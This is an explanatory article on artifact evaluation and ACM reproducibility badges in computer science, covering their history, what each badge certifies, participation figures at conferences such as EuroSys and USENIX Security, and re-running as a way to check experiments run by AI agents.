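# Artifact evaluation and reproducibility badges in computer science, and re-running as a check on agent-run experiments

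## What is artifact evaluation, and why did computer scientists start it?

Artifact evaluation (AE) is a review of the code, data and other materials behind a computer science paper. Conferences hold it separately from the review of the paper itself, usually after accepting the paper. Suppose a database paper reports a new algorithm that answers queries three times as fast as the usual one. A volunteer on the conference's committee downloads the authors' code, installs it by their instructions and runs both algorithms on a different machine, where the new one is 2.5 times as fast. That is close enough under the current rules of ACM SIGMOD, the database group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). Reviewers look for the overall behaviour that supports the paper's conclusions, such as one algorithm's clear lead over another, and do not expect identical timings on different hardware.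 The paper then carries a badge, so readers know that someone besides the authors has obtained the speed-up.

The materials are called the paper's artifact. Most artifacts consist of code and data, but a trained model, a test suite or a machine-checked proof also counts. The 2026 rules of SPLASH, the event that hosts the programming-languages conference OOPSLA, exclude only proofs on paper, because the committee lacks the time and expertise to review them carefully. The volunteers, mostly doctoral students and early-career researchers, form an artifact evaluation committee (AEC). The mark is called a badge, and different badges stand for different levels of review.

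In a re-run, like the volunteer's in the example, someone else runs the authors' code on the authors' data to check whether it produces the reported results. A replication takes more work, because an independent team studies the same question without the authors' artifact, for instance by writing the algorithm from the paper's description. If a bug in the original code inflates the speed-up, a re-run will probably reproduce the inflated result, but a team that writes its own code has a fair chance of noticing the problem.

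In *Lessons Learned from Five Years of Artifact Evaluations at EuroSys*, D'Elia, Doudali and colleagues (2025) draw on their experience of chairing artifact evaluation at a large systems conference. They point out that peer reviewers traditionally judge whether a paper's conclusions make sense, but are not expected to check whether the data are real. A reviewer who reads of a threefold speed-up can ask whether the comparison was fair and whether the benchmarks suit the claim, but takes the measurements on trust. This leaves room for honest error and, hopefully less often, fraud.

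### The first committees

Database researchers made the first organised attempt to close this gap. For its 2008 conference, SIGMOD asked everyone who submitted a paper to upload their code and data within a month of the paper deadline, with instructions for regenerating each table and figure. Under ACM SIGMOD's *Experimental Repeatability Requirements*, taking part was optional and did not affect acceptance, though authors who declined had to explain why. Those who succeeded could print "The results in this paper were verified by the SIGMOD repeatability committee" in their paper.

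*The Repeatability Experiment of SIGMOD 2008*, by Manolescu, Afanasiev and colleagues, reports that 288 of the 436 submissions took part. The committee was small and concentrated on papers that looked likely to be accepted. It repeated all the experiments for 29 of the 78 accepted papers, some for 14 and none for 10. For the other 25, the authors sent nothing to run, and in all but one case they gave a reason, such as intellectual property or confidential data.

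The committee could repeat nothing from eleven papers, including one that was rejected. Three needed hardware that the committee did not have, two needed software that it could not get, one had code that would not install, and five had code that crashed or otherwise stopped before the experiments finished. No completed run contradicted any of the eleven papers. In one case the authors had sent the wrong version of their code, and the committee later repeated everything.

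One author objected to the whole idea because the program was deterministic, so running it again would not reveal a mistake in it. Manolescu and colleagues agreed, but said they aimed to establish that the code gives similar results when someone else runs it, not to judge whether experiments were right or wrong. The exercise could still catch errors indirectly, since another author reported finding a minor mistake while preparing the package. Manolescu, Manegold and colleagues describe in *SIGMOD 2009 RWE* how the committee took only accepted papers in 2009 and added tests with parameters that the authors had not reported. These extra tests partly answer the objection.

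Most other conferences copied their form of artifact evaluation from software engineering. In 2011 Andreas Zeller, program chair of the conference ESEC/FSE, asked Carlo Ghezzi and Shriram Krishnamurthi to run a committee for artifacts. Krishnamurthi (2012) gives the motives in *Artifact Evaluation for Software Conferences*. It seemed ironic that fields centred on software did not evaluate the software behind their papers. Leaving artifacts unexamined allowed sloppiness and, in extreme cases, dishonesty. It also subtly penalized people who took the trouble to implement and test their ideas vigorously, presumably because a paper with a flimsy prototype could earn the same credit for less work.

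Some of the people the organisers consulted thought an extra step was unfair to authors, or doubted that packaging an artifact was worth the effort. Others feared that research groups would have to give away tools before they had got enough use out of them, that companies would refuse to share, or that authors would avoid the conference. In response, the organisers started artifact evaluation only after paper decisions were out, so that a poor artifact could not get a paper rejected. They also kept artifacts confidential and let authors keep a negative verdict private. In *The Real Software Crisis*, Krishnamurthi and Vitek (2015) call the separation from paper acceptance a compromise that was necessary to get the process approved.

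That compromise has lasted, and SIGMOD still promises authors that it will not publish failures. As a result, a reader can't tell whether a paper without a badge failed the evaluation or its authors never applied.

The organisers filled the committee with doctoral students and recent graduates, which was their most controversial choice after the decision to have a committee at all. Krishnamurthi expected them to know current software tools better than senior reviewers, to have more time and to answer faster, and hoped the work would shape the next generation's view of artifacts. In Krishnamurthi's experience, senior reviewers too often handed their reviewing to students anyway and passed on the result without reading it.

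Twelve members reviewed that first batch. Artifacts were submitted for 14 of the 34 accepted papers, and seven of the 14 met or exceeded expectations, according to Krishnamurthi's companion page on the 2011 process. Reviewers based their expectations on the paper's own claims. They could test a compiler on any Java program if the paper claimed it handled the whole language, but only on programs without loops if the paper claimed no more than that.

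Krishnamurthi also asked the paper reviewers whether an artifact committee would have helped them. They had discussed 58 papers, and for 29 of them every reviewer said that it would have answered important questions. Krishnamurthi admits that the organisers' presence in the room during the vote may have raised the figure. Still, the result suggests that experienced reviewers wanted information they could not get from the text.

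### Looking for the missing code

The early committees saw only what authors chose to send. Christian Collberg and Todd Proebsting, at the University of Arizona, looked for artifacts that had not been submitted. In *Repeatability in Computer Systems Research* (Collberg and Proebsting, 2016), they trace their interest to a paper from a leading security conference in 2012, whose analyses they believed they could defeat. They asked the paper's authors for the prototype and got no answer. They then tried to rebuild it from the description but found, among other problems, that the text used a variable without defining it. When they sent questions, one author replied but remembered little of the work. After a public-records request, the authors' university could not find a confirmed copy of the source code and wanted $2,263.66 to search for and release the authors' emails, which Collberg and Proebsting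 declined to pay.

The study that followed covered 601 papers from eight conferences and five journals. Student assistants set aside papers whose results did not depend on code or needed unusual hardware. They also set aside some papers to avoid sending one author several requests. They looked for the code behind the remaining papers in the text, on the authors' websites and in public code repositories, and wrote to the authors if they couldn't find it. Code that took more than two months to arrive counted as unavailable. One assistant then had 30 minutes to build the system, or turn its source code into a working program. If that failed, a second assistant tried without a time limit.

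Collberg and Proebsting tested what they call "weak repeatability", which means that the code is available and can be built. They did not check whether the programs gave the published results. Of the papers that remained in the study, 32.3% passed within 30 minutes and 48.3% passed with unlimited time. The share rose to 54.0% when they included systems that they could not build but that the authors said would build with reasonable effort.

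Authors who turned down the requests for code were mostly apologetic. They explained that the only student who knew how to operate the prototype had left, that three disks had crashed at once, that a company owned the code, or that nobody had ever meant to release it. Published code also did not always match the version used for the paper. Of 177 authors who answered a question about this, 83.1% said the two were the same apart from trivial fixes. Another 12.4% said they could still supply the right version, and 4.5% said they could not, so even a flawless re-run of their published code would test a different program from the one in the paper.

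Brown University's *Examining “Reproducibility in Computer Science”* soon re-checked the study by inviting the public to repeat the builds from an early version of the results. Volunteers found that 34 systems on the Arizona list of failures did build, and confirmed the failure of only two. One cannot compute a corrected rate from these numbers, because volunteers chose which papers to look at and nobody had retried 77 of the listed failures. Collberg and Proebsting themselves used a survey of authors to correct misclassified papers. When a re-run fails, the fault may lie with the person who ran the code, and a second person has to try it to find out.

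Collberg and Proebsting were pessimistic about solving the problem. They thought its root cause was sociological, because researchers earn little professional recognition for producing solid artifacts or repeating their peers' work.

### From a front-page stamp to the ACM badges

A badge is meant to give authors a little public credit for their artifacts. In 2011 authors could announce a good verdict however they liked. Two years later OOPSLA held its first AE, and the committee's chairs designed a stamp for the front page of papers with accepted artifacts. OOPSLA took 50 papers that year, and the committee accepted 18 of the 21 artifacts that authors submitted. In *Artifact Evaluation Artifact*, the chairs, Blackburn and Hauswirth (2013), wrote that their goal was to empower others to build on a paper's contributions. AE has ever since served both this purpose and the separate one of catching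 sloppiness or dishonesty. A tool can be pleasant to reuse even if nobody has confirmed the numbers in the paper, and scripts that reproduce those numbers exactly can be too tangled to use for anything else.

ACM later introduced a common set of badges, whose terms caused some confusion. According to slides from a UC Santa Cruz seminar (2018), ACM at that time used "replicability" to mean that a third party had re-executed the original artifact, and "reproducibility" to mean that someone had re-implemented it. ACM swapped the two words in version 1.1 of its policy, dated 24 August 2020 according to EAPLS (2021), a European programming-languages association that adopted the badge design. There are now five badges. Available, Functional and Reusable concern the artifact. Reproduced means that others obtained the main results with the help of the authors' artifact, and Replicated means that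 they did so without it. Readers of papers from before the change have to check how each paper uses the terms.

Collberg and Proebsting counted 19 computer science conferences that had tried AE by January 2016, most visibly in programming languages and software engineering. In *Artifact Evaluation*, a 2026 talk to prospective reviewers, Stoica says that AE reached security in 2017, at the conference WiSec, and computer systems in 2019, at SOSP, the main operating-systems symposium. EuroSys followed in 2021. In high-performance computing, UC Santa Cruz's *Reproducible Evaluation of Systems* records a series of workshops on reproducible evaluation held alongside the conference HPDC from 2018. Stoica also includes artificial intelligence and machine learning among the fields that AE has reached.

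### Experiments that AI agents run

Machine learning is also where peer reviewers' trust in authors has become harder to justify. In an agent-run experiment, an AI agent (a model that can write and execute programs over many steps) writes the code, runs it and writes up the results with little human intervention. The person who submits the paper may not have watched the runs or read all the code, so they may not know firsthand whether the numbers came from the experiment described.

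Laboratory science has an older way of making someone answerable for results. Good laboratory practice (GLP) is a set of rules for non-clinical safety studies, such as toxicology tests, whose results go to regulators. The rules require a named person to take responsibility for a study's conduct and report by signing and dating it, which is called a GLP-style signature here.

A conference or laboratory that receives agent-run experiments could require a person to sign for the work, or it could have someone else run the agent's code and compare the output with the write-up. Whether the re-run is a better check than the signature depends first on what a badge from a re-run certifies.

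## What does each badge certify?

ACM sorts its five badges into three categories. Available is the only badge in its category. Functional and Reusable are two levels of a badge for evaluated artifacts, and Reproduced and Replicated are two levels of a badge for validated results. The definitions here come from version 1.1 of ACM's policy, as set out in the *Call for Artifacts Submissions* for ICSE 2027, a software engineering conference. ICSA 2027, a software architecture conference, also bases its criteria on version 1.1, so ACM does not appear to have revised the definitions since 2020.

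To see what the definitions require, suppose a paper presents a new way to train an image classifier and reports 93% accuracy, compared with 90% for the standard method. Its artifact consists of the training code, the images, the trained models and a script that measures accuracy.

### Available

The team earns Available by placing its artifact in a public archive with a plan to keep it permanently. The files must be relevant to the paper and add something to its text, but they need not be complete, so the images alone would be enough. Nobody has to run them. ETAPS, a group of European software conferences, allows the badge in principle even for an artifact that partly contradicts the paper. If the new method reached only 91% in the team's training logs, the paper could still be Available.

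Conferences differ on who checks an artifact for the Available badge. At the compiler conference CGO, the publisher awards the badge without a formal audit once the authors provide a link, according to CGO's *Call for Artifacts*. OOPSLA's *Call for Artifacts* says that even an artifact that failed evaluation can be Available, because the committee does not control the badge. Reviewers for the privacy conference PETS confirm that they can download the artifact, that it has a licence and that it is relevant. The badge does not imply that anyone ran the code, according to the 2025 PETS rules in secartifacts' *Badges*.

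Venues also disagree about which archives count as permanent. In 2021, EuroSys accepted the code-hosting site GitHub if authors identified the exact version, according to sysartifacts' *Available Badges*. USENIX Security's *Badges* for 2025 rules out GitHub and requires the Available badge for every accepted paper.

### Functional and Reusable

For the Functional badge, reviewers judge whether the artifact is documented (it lists its contents and has enough instructions to use it), consistent (it contributes to the paper's main results), complete (it includes the relevant components as far as possible) and exercisable (its scripts run). Authors can leave out proprietary components if they explain how to obtain them. The artifact must also include "appropriate evidence of verification and validation", which the definition does not explain.

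A reviewer doesn't have to see 93% accuracy for any of this. Many venues, including EuroSys, ask only for a minimal working example, as D'Elia and colleagues report. A reviewer might train the classifier on one percent of the images for a few minutes and get 40% accuracy, which would be good enough because the program ran as described.

PETS lets authors substitute a worse-performing dummy for a model they cannot share, and shorten a long training run. They should then also supply the full results so that reviewers can test the later stages. Reviewers can then confirm that the plotting script produces the paper's figure from those results, but not where the results came from.

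Other conferences expect more. In 2024, the organisers of MICRO, a computer architecture conference, usually asked for a small data set that would validate at least some of the results, according to cTuning, which hosts artifact-evaluation guides for several conferences. In 2025, POPL, a programming-languages conference, reserved its Functional badge for artifacts that reviewers could show supported the paper's claims. A Functional badge from POPL may therefore be much better evidence for a paper's results than one from EuroSys.

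A Reusable artifact must meet all the Functional criteria and be documented and organised well enough for other people to adapt it. It must also follow the research community's norms for artifacts of its type. OOPSLA looks for examples, tests, instructions for new inputs and packaging that lets another project use the artifact as a component. It acknowledges that these criteria are less clear-cut than those for Functional. In 2020 the artifact evaluation organisers at cTuning found ACM's criteria "quite vague" and were not awarding the badge.

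A reviewer of the classifier might test whether the training code still works on a different set of images, without checking the accuracy figures.

### Reproduced and Replicated

For a Reproduced badge, the re-run results have to agree with the paper's within a tolerance acceptable for the type of experiment, and any differences should not change the paper's main claims.

ACM gives no figures for the tolerance, so reviewers have to use their judgement. OOPSLA encourages authors to state what results they expect. In its example, a paper reports that 970 of 1,031 benchmarks pass, and the authors warn that as few as 930 may pass on a slower virtual machine. For the classifier, a reviewer who got 92.4% and 90.2% would probably award the badge. A reviewer who got 90.5% and 90.3% should not, because the new method's advantage has almost vanished, even though both figures are within three points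 of the published ones.

According to D'Elia and colleagues, committees usually award badges after evaluating only some of the experiments, working from a list of major claims that each paper's authors drew up. Committee members have sometimes asked why the list left out parts of the paper they considered important. OOPSLA is stricter and expects reviewers to confirm every claim except minor ones that the authors have very good reasons to omit, but reviewers may still skip the full version of a very long experiment.

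Long running times are a particular problem in machine learning. The cTuning guide for MICRO 2023 warned that some artifacts might be unable to earn the Reproduced badge because retraining a deep-learning model can take weeks or months. The security conference IEEE S&P will accept scaled-down experiments in 2027 if the authors explain convincingly why they are meaningful. If a reviewer trains the classifier on a tenth of the images and the new method still outperforms the old one, that supports the claim that it is better, but hardly the reported figure of 93%.

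ACM's definition also says that the results must come from "a subsequent study", which venues interpret differently. Most venues that award Reproduced accept the committee's own re-run during artifact evaluation. ETAPS advises its committees to be careful, since the phrase may require more than they can do in a time-limited evaluation. ICSE takes the phrase literally and gives the badge only to papers from earlier years whose reproduction is reported in a peer-reviewed publication.

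For the classifier paper to earn Replicated, another laboratory would have to write its own training code and find a similar gain in accuracy. Ordinary AE cannot lead to this badge, because reviewers work with the authors' files. ICSE again requires a peer-reviewed publication, and links to it from the badge on the original paper. Of the five badges, Replicated protects best against bugs in the original code, but it does not show that the code works or that the authors ever shared it.

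### Reading badges from before 2020

ACM swapped the last two names, so readers of older papers have to exchange them. The version 1.0 column below follows the definitions recorded in *SIGIR Initiative to Implement ACM Artifact Review and Badging* (Ferro and Kelly, 2018).

| How others obtained the results | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| With the authors' artifact | Results Replicated | Results Reproduced |
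| Without the authors' artifact | Results Reproduced | Results Replicated |

ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) explains that the swap followed discussions with the National Information Standards Organization and brought computing into line with other sciences. Badges issued up to 14 May 2020 fall under version 1.0, and later ones fall under version 1.1. ACM did not change the old papers but said it would link their digital library pages to the right definitions.

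New badges show the version number, which is a safer guide to their meaning than the year. CGO's rules for 2027 still use the name "Results replicated" for the badge given for re-runs of the authors' artifact, then use "Results Validated and Reproduced" for the same badge further down the page.

### Did the code produce the published numbers?

The Functional badge is evidence that the code runs, and the Reproduced badge is evidence that it can produce numbers close to the reported ones. No badge requires evaluators to check whether the published numbers came from the code.

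The classifier team might have got its 93% from an earlier version of the program that it has since lost, or copied the figure from the wrong row of a spreadsheet. The paper can still earn Reproduced if the version in the artifact happens to reach 92.4%. AE can make the two versions differ more, because authors often change their artifacts in response to reviewers' comments, as IEEE S&P notes. The changes help later users, but the code that passes may differ from the code that produced the paper's results.

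Even a matching output needs some scrutiny, since a script could simply print stored results. sysartifacts' *Badges*, in its 2023 checklist for the operating-systems conference SOSP, therefore asks authors to document their scripts so that others can see how they correspond to the claims, and adds that "merely producing the right output is not enough". Someone who has served on such committees since 2021 doubts that this scrutiny achieves much, writing in neuromancer.sk's *The goals of artifact evaluation* that reviewers, with the time they have, are very unlikely to spot a bug that invalidates the findings and even less likely to catch an author who fakes the results.

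If a full re-run agrees with the paper, it may not matter much where the original number came from, because the re-run is new evidence for the claim. The origin matters more when an experiment is too expensive to repeat in full, or when the re-run disagrees and someone has to work out why. Establishing the origin would take evidence from the time of the original run, such as a sealed run record, which is a log that an outside party signs and that readers can check for later changes.

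### How conferences adapt the definitions

EuroSys turns ACM's definitions into checklists of concrete criteria for authors and reviewers. In a survey reported by D’Elia and colleagues, members of its 2022 committee said the checklists made evaluation easier. CAIS's *Badges*, for a 2026 ACM conference, also lists specific criteria. To earn Reproduced, authors must supply a single script for each experiment and another that presents the output much as the paper does. Unless something goes wrong, the evaluator should need no more than a few minutes of active work.

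Computer systems venues such as EuroSys generally use the Available, Functional and Reproduced badges, while software engineering venues place more emphasis on Reusable. In 2026, ICSE's *Call for Artifacts Submissions* urged authors to aim for Reusable because a merely Functional artifact might not be good enough for others to build on.

CHES, a conference on cryptographic hardware, has moved in the same direction. It offered a Results Reproduced badge in 2024, but its *Evaluation* page for 2025 lists only Available and Functional, with reusability among the criteria for Functional. The conference gave no public reason. According to neuromancer.sk, the experiments may have been too hard to repeat because they often need expensive or custom-built equipment.

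Some venues use the same badge names for different standards. At the SysTEX workshop, Reusable can mean that the code runs and that reviewers could reproduce at least some results. IISWC, which follows the badge scheme of the engineering society IEEE, expects an Available artifact to be "reasonable and complete", while ACM does not require completeness. IISWC also has a Reviewed badge for artifacts that run and produce the outputs described.

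Venues also differ on private code. CAIS lets authors earn Functional and Reproduced for an artifact they cannot release, whereas IEEE S&P refuses to evaluate proprietary artifacts that will never become public. When the artifact stays private, readers get only the badge, whose value depends entirely on how well the reviewers did their job.

### Reuse or verification?

Much of this variation comes from an unresolved dispute about what AE is for. The dispute surfaced at a 2023 panel at HotOS, an operating-systems workshop. According to *HotOS XIX Panel Report* (De Viti, Pirelli and Anand, 2023), participants agreed that AE should mainly ensure that others can obtain and reuse an artifact. They did not want verifying the authors' results to be the primary goal, because it takes authors and evaluators too much time. Most of the audience also thought that the reproduction work done in AE fell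 well below the required standard, and most wondered whether to drop the reproducibility badge.

One participant asked whether computer science had enough fraud to justify checking every paper. Most thought it didn't, and the report quotes the view that "there is no reason for the AECs to be the police". They saw at most some sloppiness, which called for a sanity check. This position is reasonable if authors know how they got their results, but it is weaker for agent-run experiments, where authors may not know.

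The participants agreed that reviewers should still check whether an artifact provides what its authors promised in the paper, partly because this would push authors to admit limits, such as a tool's inability to handle multithreaded Java programs.

neuromancer.sk also worries that Reproduced crowds out reuse, having seen artifacts pass every listed check although their code was a nightmare to work with. Zilberman and Moore, in *Thoughts about Artifact Badging*, have nearly the opposite concern. They argue that a scheme focused on reuse can miss limitations in a system's design or in the way its authors evaluated it, and want reviewers to vary the inputs and examine the evaluation methods. That would test more than a plain re-run does, but it would also take the time that the HotOS participants said reviewers lacked.

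Readers can't easily compare badges when the criteria are vague. D'Elia and colleagues call ACM's definitions "more descriptive than prescriptive" and complain of a "hidden curriculum" that only people who have been through several evaluations are likely to know.

ACM left the details open on purpose. Timperley, Herckis and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding and Improving Artifact Sharing in Software Engineering Research*, quote an earlier version of ACM's policy, which said it was "still too early to establish more specific guidelines" and that the diversity of computing might make them undesirable. That diversity is a good reason to judge a machine-checked proof differently from a timing experiment, but not to vary the criteria between editions of the same conference. D'Elia and colleagues also consider such variation a risk, and propose a permanent steering committee to maintain the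 guides for authors and evaluators from one year to the next.

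## How many papers take part, and how many earn each badge?

EuroSys accepted 293 papers from 2021 to 2025, and 75 of them, about one in four, earned the Reproduced badge. The yearly counts come from D’Elia and colleagues, who chaired artifact evaluation there.

| Year | Accepted papers | Submitted an artifact | Available | Functional | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 38 | 22 | 21 | 18 | 14 |
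| 2022 | 45 | 33 | 33 | 27 | 20 |
| 2023 | 54 | 32 | 31 | 24 | 8 |
| 2024 | 71 | 33 | 32 | 25 | 12 |
| 2025 | 85 | 45 | 44 | 42 | 21 |
| Total | 293 | 165 | 161 | 136 | 75 |
| Share of accepted papers | 100% | 56% | 55% | 46% | 26% |

Papers drop out mainly at two points. Authors submitted no artifact for 128 papers, and 61 fewer papers earned the Reproduced badge than the Functional badge. Only four of the 165 submitted artifacts missed the Available badge.

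D'Elia and colleagues give slightly different percentages in their text, 58% for participation and 28% for Reproduced, because they averaged the five yearly rates. That gives the 38 papers of 2021 as much weight as the 85 of 2025. A more serious discrepancy is in their introduction, where they write that around 50% of accepted papers are considered reproducible. By their own counts the figure is 26%, and only the shares for Available and Functional are near 50%.

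They also write that 47% of the participating papers applied for the Reproduced badge, but 47% is the average share that received it. The success rates in their appendix imply that roughly 110 of the 165 papers (two thirds) applied and about 68% of those received the badge.

This changes the explanation for 2023, when only eight papers earned the badge. D'Elia and colleagues describe a dip in applications to 25%, but at that year's success rate of 40%, eight badges imply 20 applicants among 32 papers, about the same share as in 2025. The low number of badges was therefore mostly due to a lower success rate. The causes they list fit this reading, since long experiments, scarce hardware and poor packaging can all stop a reviewer partway through an evaluation.

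EuroSys received twice as many artifacts in 2025 as in 2021, but it also accepted more than twice as many papers. *Lessons from Five Years of Artifact Evaluation at EuroSys*, a SIGOPS blog post by the same chairs, calls participation a "steady" 58%, although the yearly rate ranged from 47% to 73%.

OSDI, another leading systems conference, saw a clearer decline. USENIX, the association that runs it, reported that 84% of accepted papers took part in 2021 and 71% in 2022. Its *OSDI '24 Call for Artifacts* gives 58% for 2023. D'Elia and colleagues describe initial excitement at EuroSys followed by a slump, and the same may have happened at OSDI.

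### Comparing conferences

At SOSP, 74% of the 99 artifacts evaluated in 2021, 2023 and 2024 earned Reproduced, according to the statistics page *SOSP*. At USENIX ATC, also a systems conference, the share was 61% from 2022 to 2024 (86 of 141 artifacts), according to *USENIX ATC*. At EuroSys it was 45% (75 of 165). The 26% figure for EuroSys is not comparable with these because it also counts accepted papers with no submitted artifact.

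Totals of evaluated artifacts can also leave out those that failed completely. ReproDB, a database of AE results from 15 systems and security conferences, held 3,031 artifacts in June 2026, but it counts only papers with at least one badge.

Participation is easier to compare as a share of accepted papers. POPL reports that authors submitted artifacts for 56% of its 2020 papers, and USENIX reports that 63% of the papers at USENIX ATC 2023 took part. Both shares are well above the roughly 40% at ESEC/FSE 2011 and OOPSLA 2013, which had early artifact evaluation committees.

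Participation has been lower at security conferences where it was voluntary. NDSS, one of the largest security conferences, had 211 papers in 2025 and evaluated 63 artifacts, or 30% of the number of papers, according to NDSS Symposium's *NDSS 2025 Welcome* (2025).

Authors who request a badge usually get it. At NDSS 2025, 97% of requests for Functional and 90% of requests for Reproduced succeeded, according to results posted by secartifacts, a site that collects AE material from security conferences. These rates are not a good guide to how the remaining papers would do, because authors choose which badges to request, and a team whose experiments are hard to repeat can request only Available or not take part.

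Some conferences award few or no Reproduced badges because of their rules. POPL's 2021 committee awarded Available, Functional and Reusable badges but did not offer a Reproduced badge. D'Elia and colleagues report that mobile-systems conferences generally discourage reproducibility badges during artifact evaluation.

ACM SIGMOD finished its 2025 round in February 2026, but it lets authors from past conferences submit artifacts later, so the participation count for any year can still rise.

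### Who stays out?

Few researchers seem to object to reproducibility in principle. In a survey of the high-performance computing community cited by D'Elia and colleagues, only 15% thought that concerns about reproducibility were exaggerated. The obstacles are mostly practical and affect some kinds of research much more than others.

Companies own much of the code behind systems papers. Large organisations often publish accounts of systems they have run for years, but may be unable to share the code or data for business or privacy reasons. Even with both, a committee member could hardly rebuild a service that runs across a company's data centres.

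Committees have tried to accommodate such authors by evaluating artifacts in confidence. POPL's reviewers may not keep or publicise any part of an artifact, so authors can include proprietary programs and restricted data. This helps a company willing to show its code to a few outsiders, though its lawyers must still give permission.

Special hardware is the next obstacle. D'Elia and colleagues describe the "baffling outcome" that some papers' experiments can be repeated only on their authors' machines. Reviewers then need remote access, which some institutions forbid, and they have to trust a computer that the authors control. The problem is growing as more papers involve machine learning, because research groups compete for powerful graphics processors (GPUs) and may not have the money to rent them for a reviewer.

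Authors also have little time. At EuroSys 2025 they had 13 days after notification of acceptance to submit the artifact, and at POPL 2021 they had a week. An author who has not prepared in advance must package the code while revising the paper.

The reward for this work is uncertain. SIGMOD's organisers say that authors who spend more time on an already accepted paper will have more impact. They add that sharing should ideally take almost no effort, because experienced researchers keep their experiments repeatable anyway.

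Citations of the artifact itself would be one measure of that impact, but ReproDB's maintainers could not confirm any by other researchers. OpenAlex, an index of scholarly work, listed 43 citations of 14 artifacts. The maintainers found that 36 were citations of the paper and six were self-citations, and they could not resolve the last one. Other people may well have used the artifacts and cited only the papers. Either way, the authors get no separate credit that a hiring committee could count.

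Some papers have little to evaluate. A committee can't run a pen-and-paper proof, and it can check raw survey answers for errors but can't re-execute them. A participation rate based on all accepted papers therefore somewhat understates how often authors take part when they can.

### Compulsory sharing at USENIX Security

USENIX Security made the Available badge compulsory in 2025. Its rules required authors to place the artifacts for accepted papers in a permanent public archive or explain why they could not. Valid reasons included licensing restrictions, non-disclosure agreements and ethical concerns, for example about interview transcripts. A team with a secret data set still had to release its code. The conference would reject papers whose authors withheld artifacts without a satisfactory reason. The Functional and Reproduced badges remained optional.

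The number of papers with the Available badge rose from 142 in 2024 to 394 in 2025, according to the statistics page *Security Conferences*. ReproDB's *Systems vs. Security* calls mandates the most effective way to increase participation.

The year 2023 is a better baseline for shares of accepted papers, because its total of 442 comes from secartifacts, while the 2025 total of 438 comes from a third-party index, papers.cool's *USENIX-Sec.2025*. The table also shows two conferences where sharing was voluntary.

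| Conference | Accepted papers | Available | Functional | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security 2023 (voluntary) | 442 | 31% | 27% | 22% |
| USENIX Security 2025 (Available compulsory) | 438 | 90% | 47% | 34% |
| NDSS 2025 (voluntary) | 211 | 29% | 28% | 21% |
| EuroSys 2025 (voluntary) | 85 | 52% | 49% | 25% |

The optional badges became more common too, perhaps partly because authors who have to archive their code anyway need less extra work to get it evaluated. But the mandate may not explain the whole increase at USENIX Security. Reproduced badges also increased at NDSS, from 26 in 2024 to 45 in 2025 and 70 in 2026, and neuromancer.sk notes that authors there can still earn the badge without releasing their artifact.

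The mandate also lowered the share of badged USENIX Security papers with a Functional badge, from 89% in 2024 to 52% in 2025. The other 190 badged papers in 2025 had an Available badge but no evidence from the committee that anything ran. An author can comply with the mandate by uploading unexplained scripts, since the rules on secartifacts do not require documentation.

Partial results for 2026 on secartifacts show the same pattern. Of 149 papers with the Available badge, 51 also had Functional and 44 had Reproduced. Some of the others, such as a study of clinicians' perceptions of security failures, may have had little to run.

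USENIX tightened the rules for 2026 by requiring authors to provide their artifacts when they submit the paper. The paper's reviewers judge any reason given for withholding them. After acceptance, the committee checks that the archived files match the ones submitted earlier and cover the paper's main contributions, according to USENIX. The conference withdraws its acceptance of any paper that fails this check, though authors can declare at submission that artifact evaluation does not apply to their work, according to secartifacts' *Submission instructions*.

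The early deadline also helps anyone tracing where published numbers came from, because reviewers see the code as it was at submission, before authors have changed it in response to an artifact committee's comments. This doesn't prove that the code produced the paper's results, but authors have had less time to change it since running the experiments.

### Should other conferences follow?

D'Elia and colleagues favour making some form of AE compulsory in the long run. Authors who know from the start that they must share their code can prepare it while reviewers read the paper, which would ease the tight schedule. They would expect academic papers to provide Available artifacts first and Functional ones later. They would not require Reproduced, which they consider too elusive and unrealistic as a general standard. Formal verification conferences already require papers that present a tool to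 pass AE, which USENIX Security does not.

Mandatory sharing would also make a missing badge more informative than it is under a voluntary scheme. A 2026 USENIX Security paper without the Available badge should either have no artifact to share or have an excuse that reviewers accepted.

The main objection to a strict rule is that it might drive some research away. Companies that cannot release their code might publish elsewhere or not at all, and the field would lose some of its few accounts of how very large systems behave. Some systems researchers also fear that if the public comes to equate badges with quality, fewer people will work on topics that are hard to reproduce, such as new hardware.

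D'Elia and colleagues would therefore exempt papers with industry authors or partners from a mandate. This would protect those papers, but it would also excuse many of the authors who don't take part now. The mandate would then mostly affect academics who could share their work but have not found it worth the trouble.

Another objection is wasted effort. Conferences reject most submissions, and authors who prepare an artifact early may have to redo it when they revise the paper for another venue. Someone also has to check the additional artifacts. For 2025, secartifacts' *Call for AEC Members* announced a sub-committee to verify that every accepted paper had released its files. It offered sub-committee members fewer full evaluations in return, which leaves less time for running artifacts.

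On balance, the USENIX Security figures support a mandate for availability, as long as readers don't take the resulting badge to mean that the artifact was tested. The share of papers earning Reproduced rose from 22% in 2023 to 34% in 2025, so the extra checking did not displace re-runs. A mandate for Reproduced would be much harder to justify. About a third of the EuroSys authors who chose to apply for it did not get it, and those who didn't apply probably had harder experiments on average.

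### Machine-learning conferences

In mid-2025, D'Elia and colleagues wrote that machine-learning venues had no artifact evaluation, and pointed to the ML Reproducibility Challenge as an alternative. Volunteers in the challenge choose papers and try to reproduce their claims. The volunteers can spend longer on a paper than an artifact committee usually can, but they cover only the papers that interest them, and they start after publication.

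Some conferences rely on authors' own statements. NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, began asking authors in 2019 to complete a reproducibility checklist with each submission, and introduced a broader one in 2021. A checklist can remind authors to report how many times they ran an experiment, but it does not require anyone to re-run the experiment.

Machine learning probably does have some AE. cTuning (2020) wrote its reviewing guidelines for "a range of systems and machine learning conferences". The clearest recent example is the ACM conference CAIS, which offers Available, Functional and Reproduced badges. ReproDB groups it with the systems conferences. AE seems to have entered machine learning mainly through systems research, where people were already used to it.

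Machine-learning experiments also go through AE when researchers publish them in other fields. At USENIX Security 2026, a paper on extracting information about training data from the tokenizers of large language models (the components that split text into pieces) earned all three badges. Several other papers on attacking or defending language models earned only the Available badge. A committee can therefore re-run at least some machine-learning research within the usual few weeks, but most agent-run machine-learning experiments would probably go to conferences with much less practice at re-running them.

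## What do reviewers check, and how long do they spend?

Most conferences that evaluate artifacts follow similar steps, and EuroSys has documented its own in detail. Suppose EuroSys accepts a paper in the autumn round for its 2025 conference. The authors have built a scheduler that shares GPUs among machine-learning jobs, and they report that jobs finish 30% sooner with it than with the usual scheduler.

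After acceptance, the team submits its code with an artifact appendix. According to D'Elia and colleagues, this document lists the hardware and software reviewers will need and the main claims the artifact supports. For each claim, it explains how to run the experiment and how to compare the outcome with the paper.

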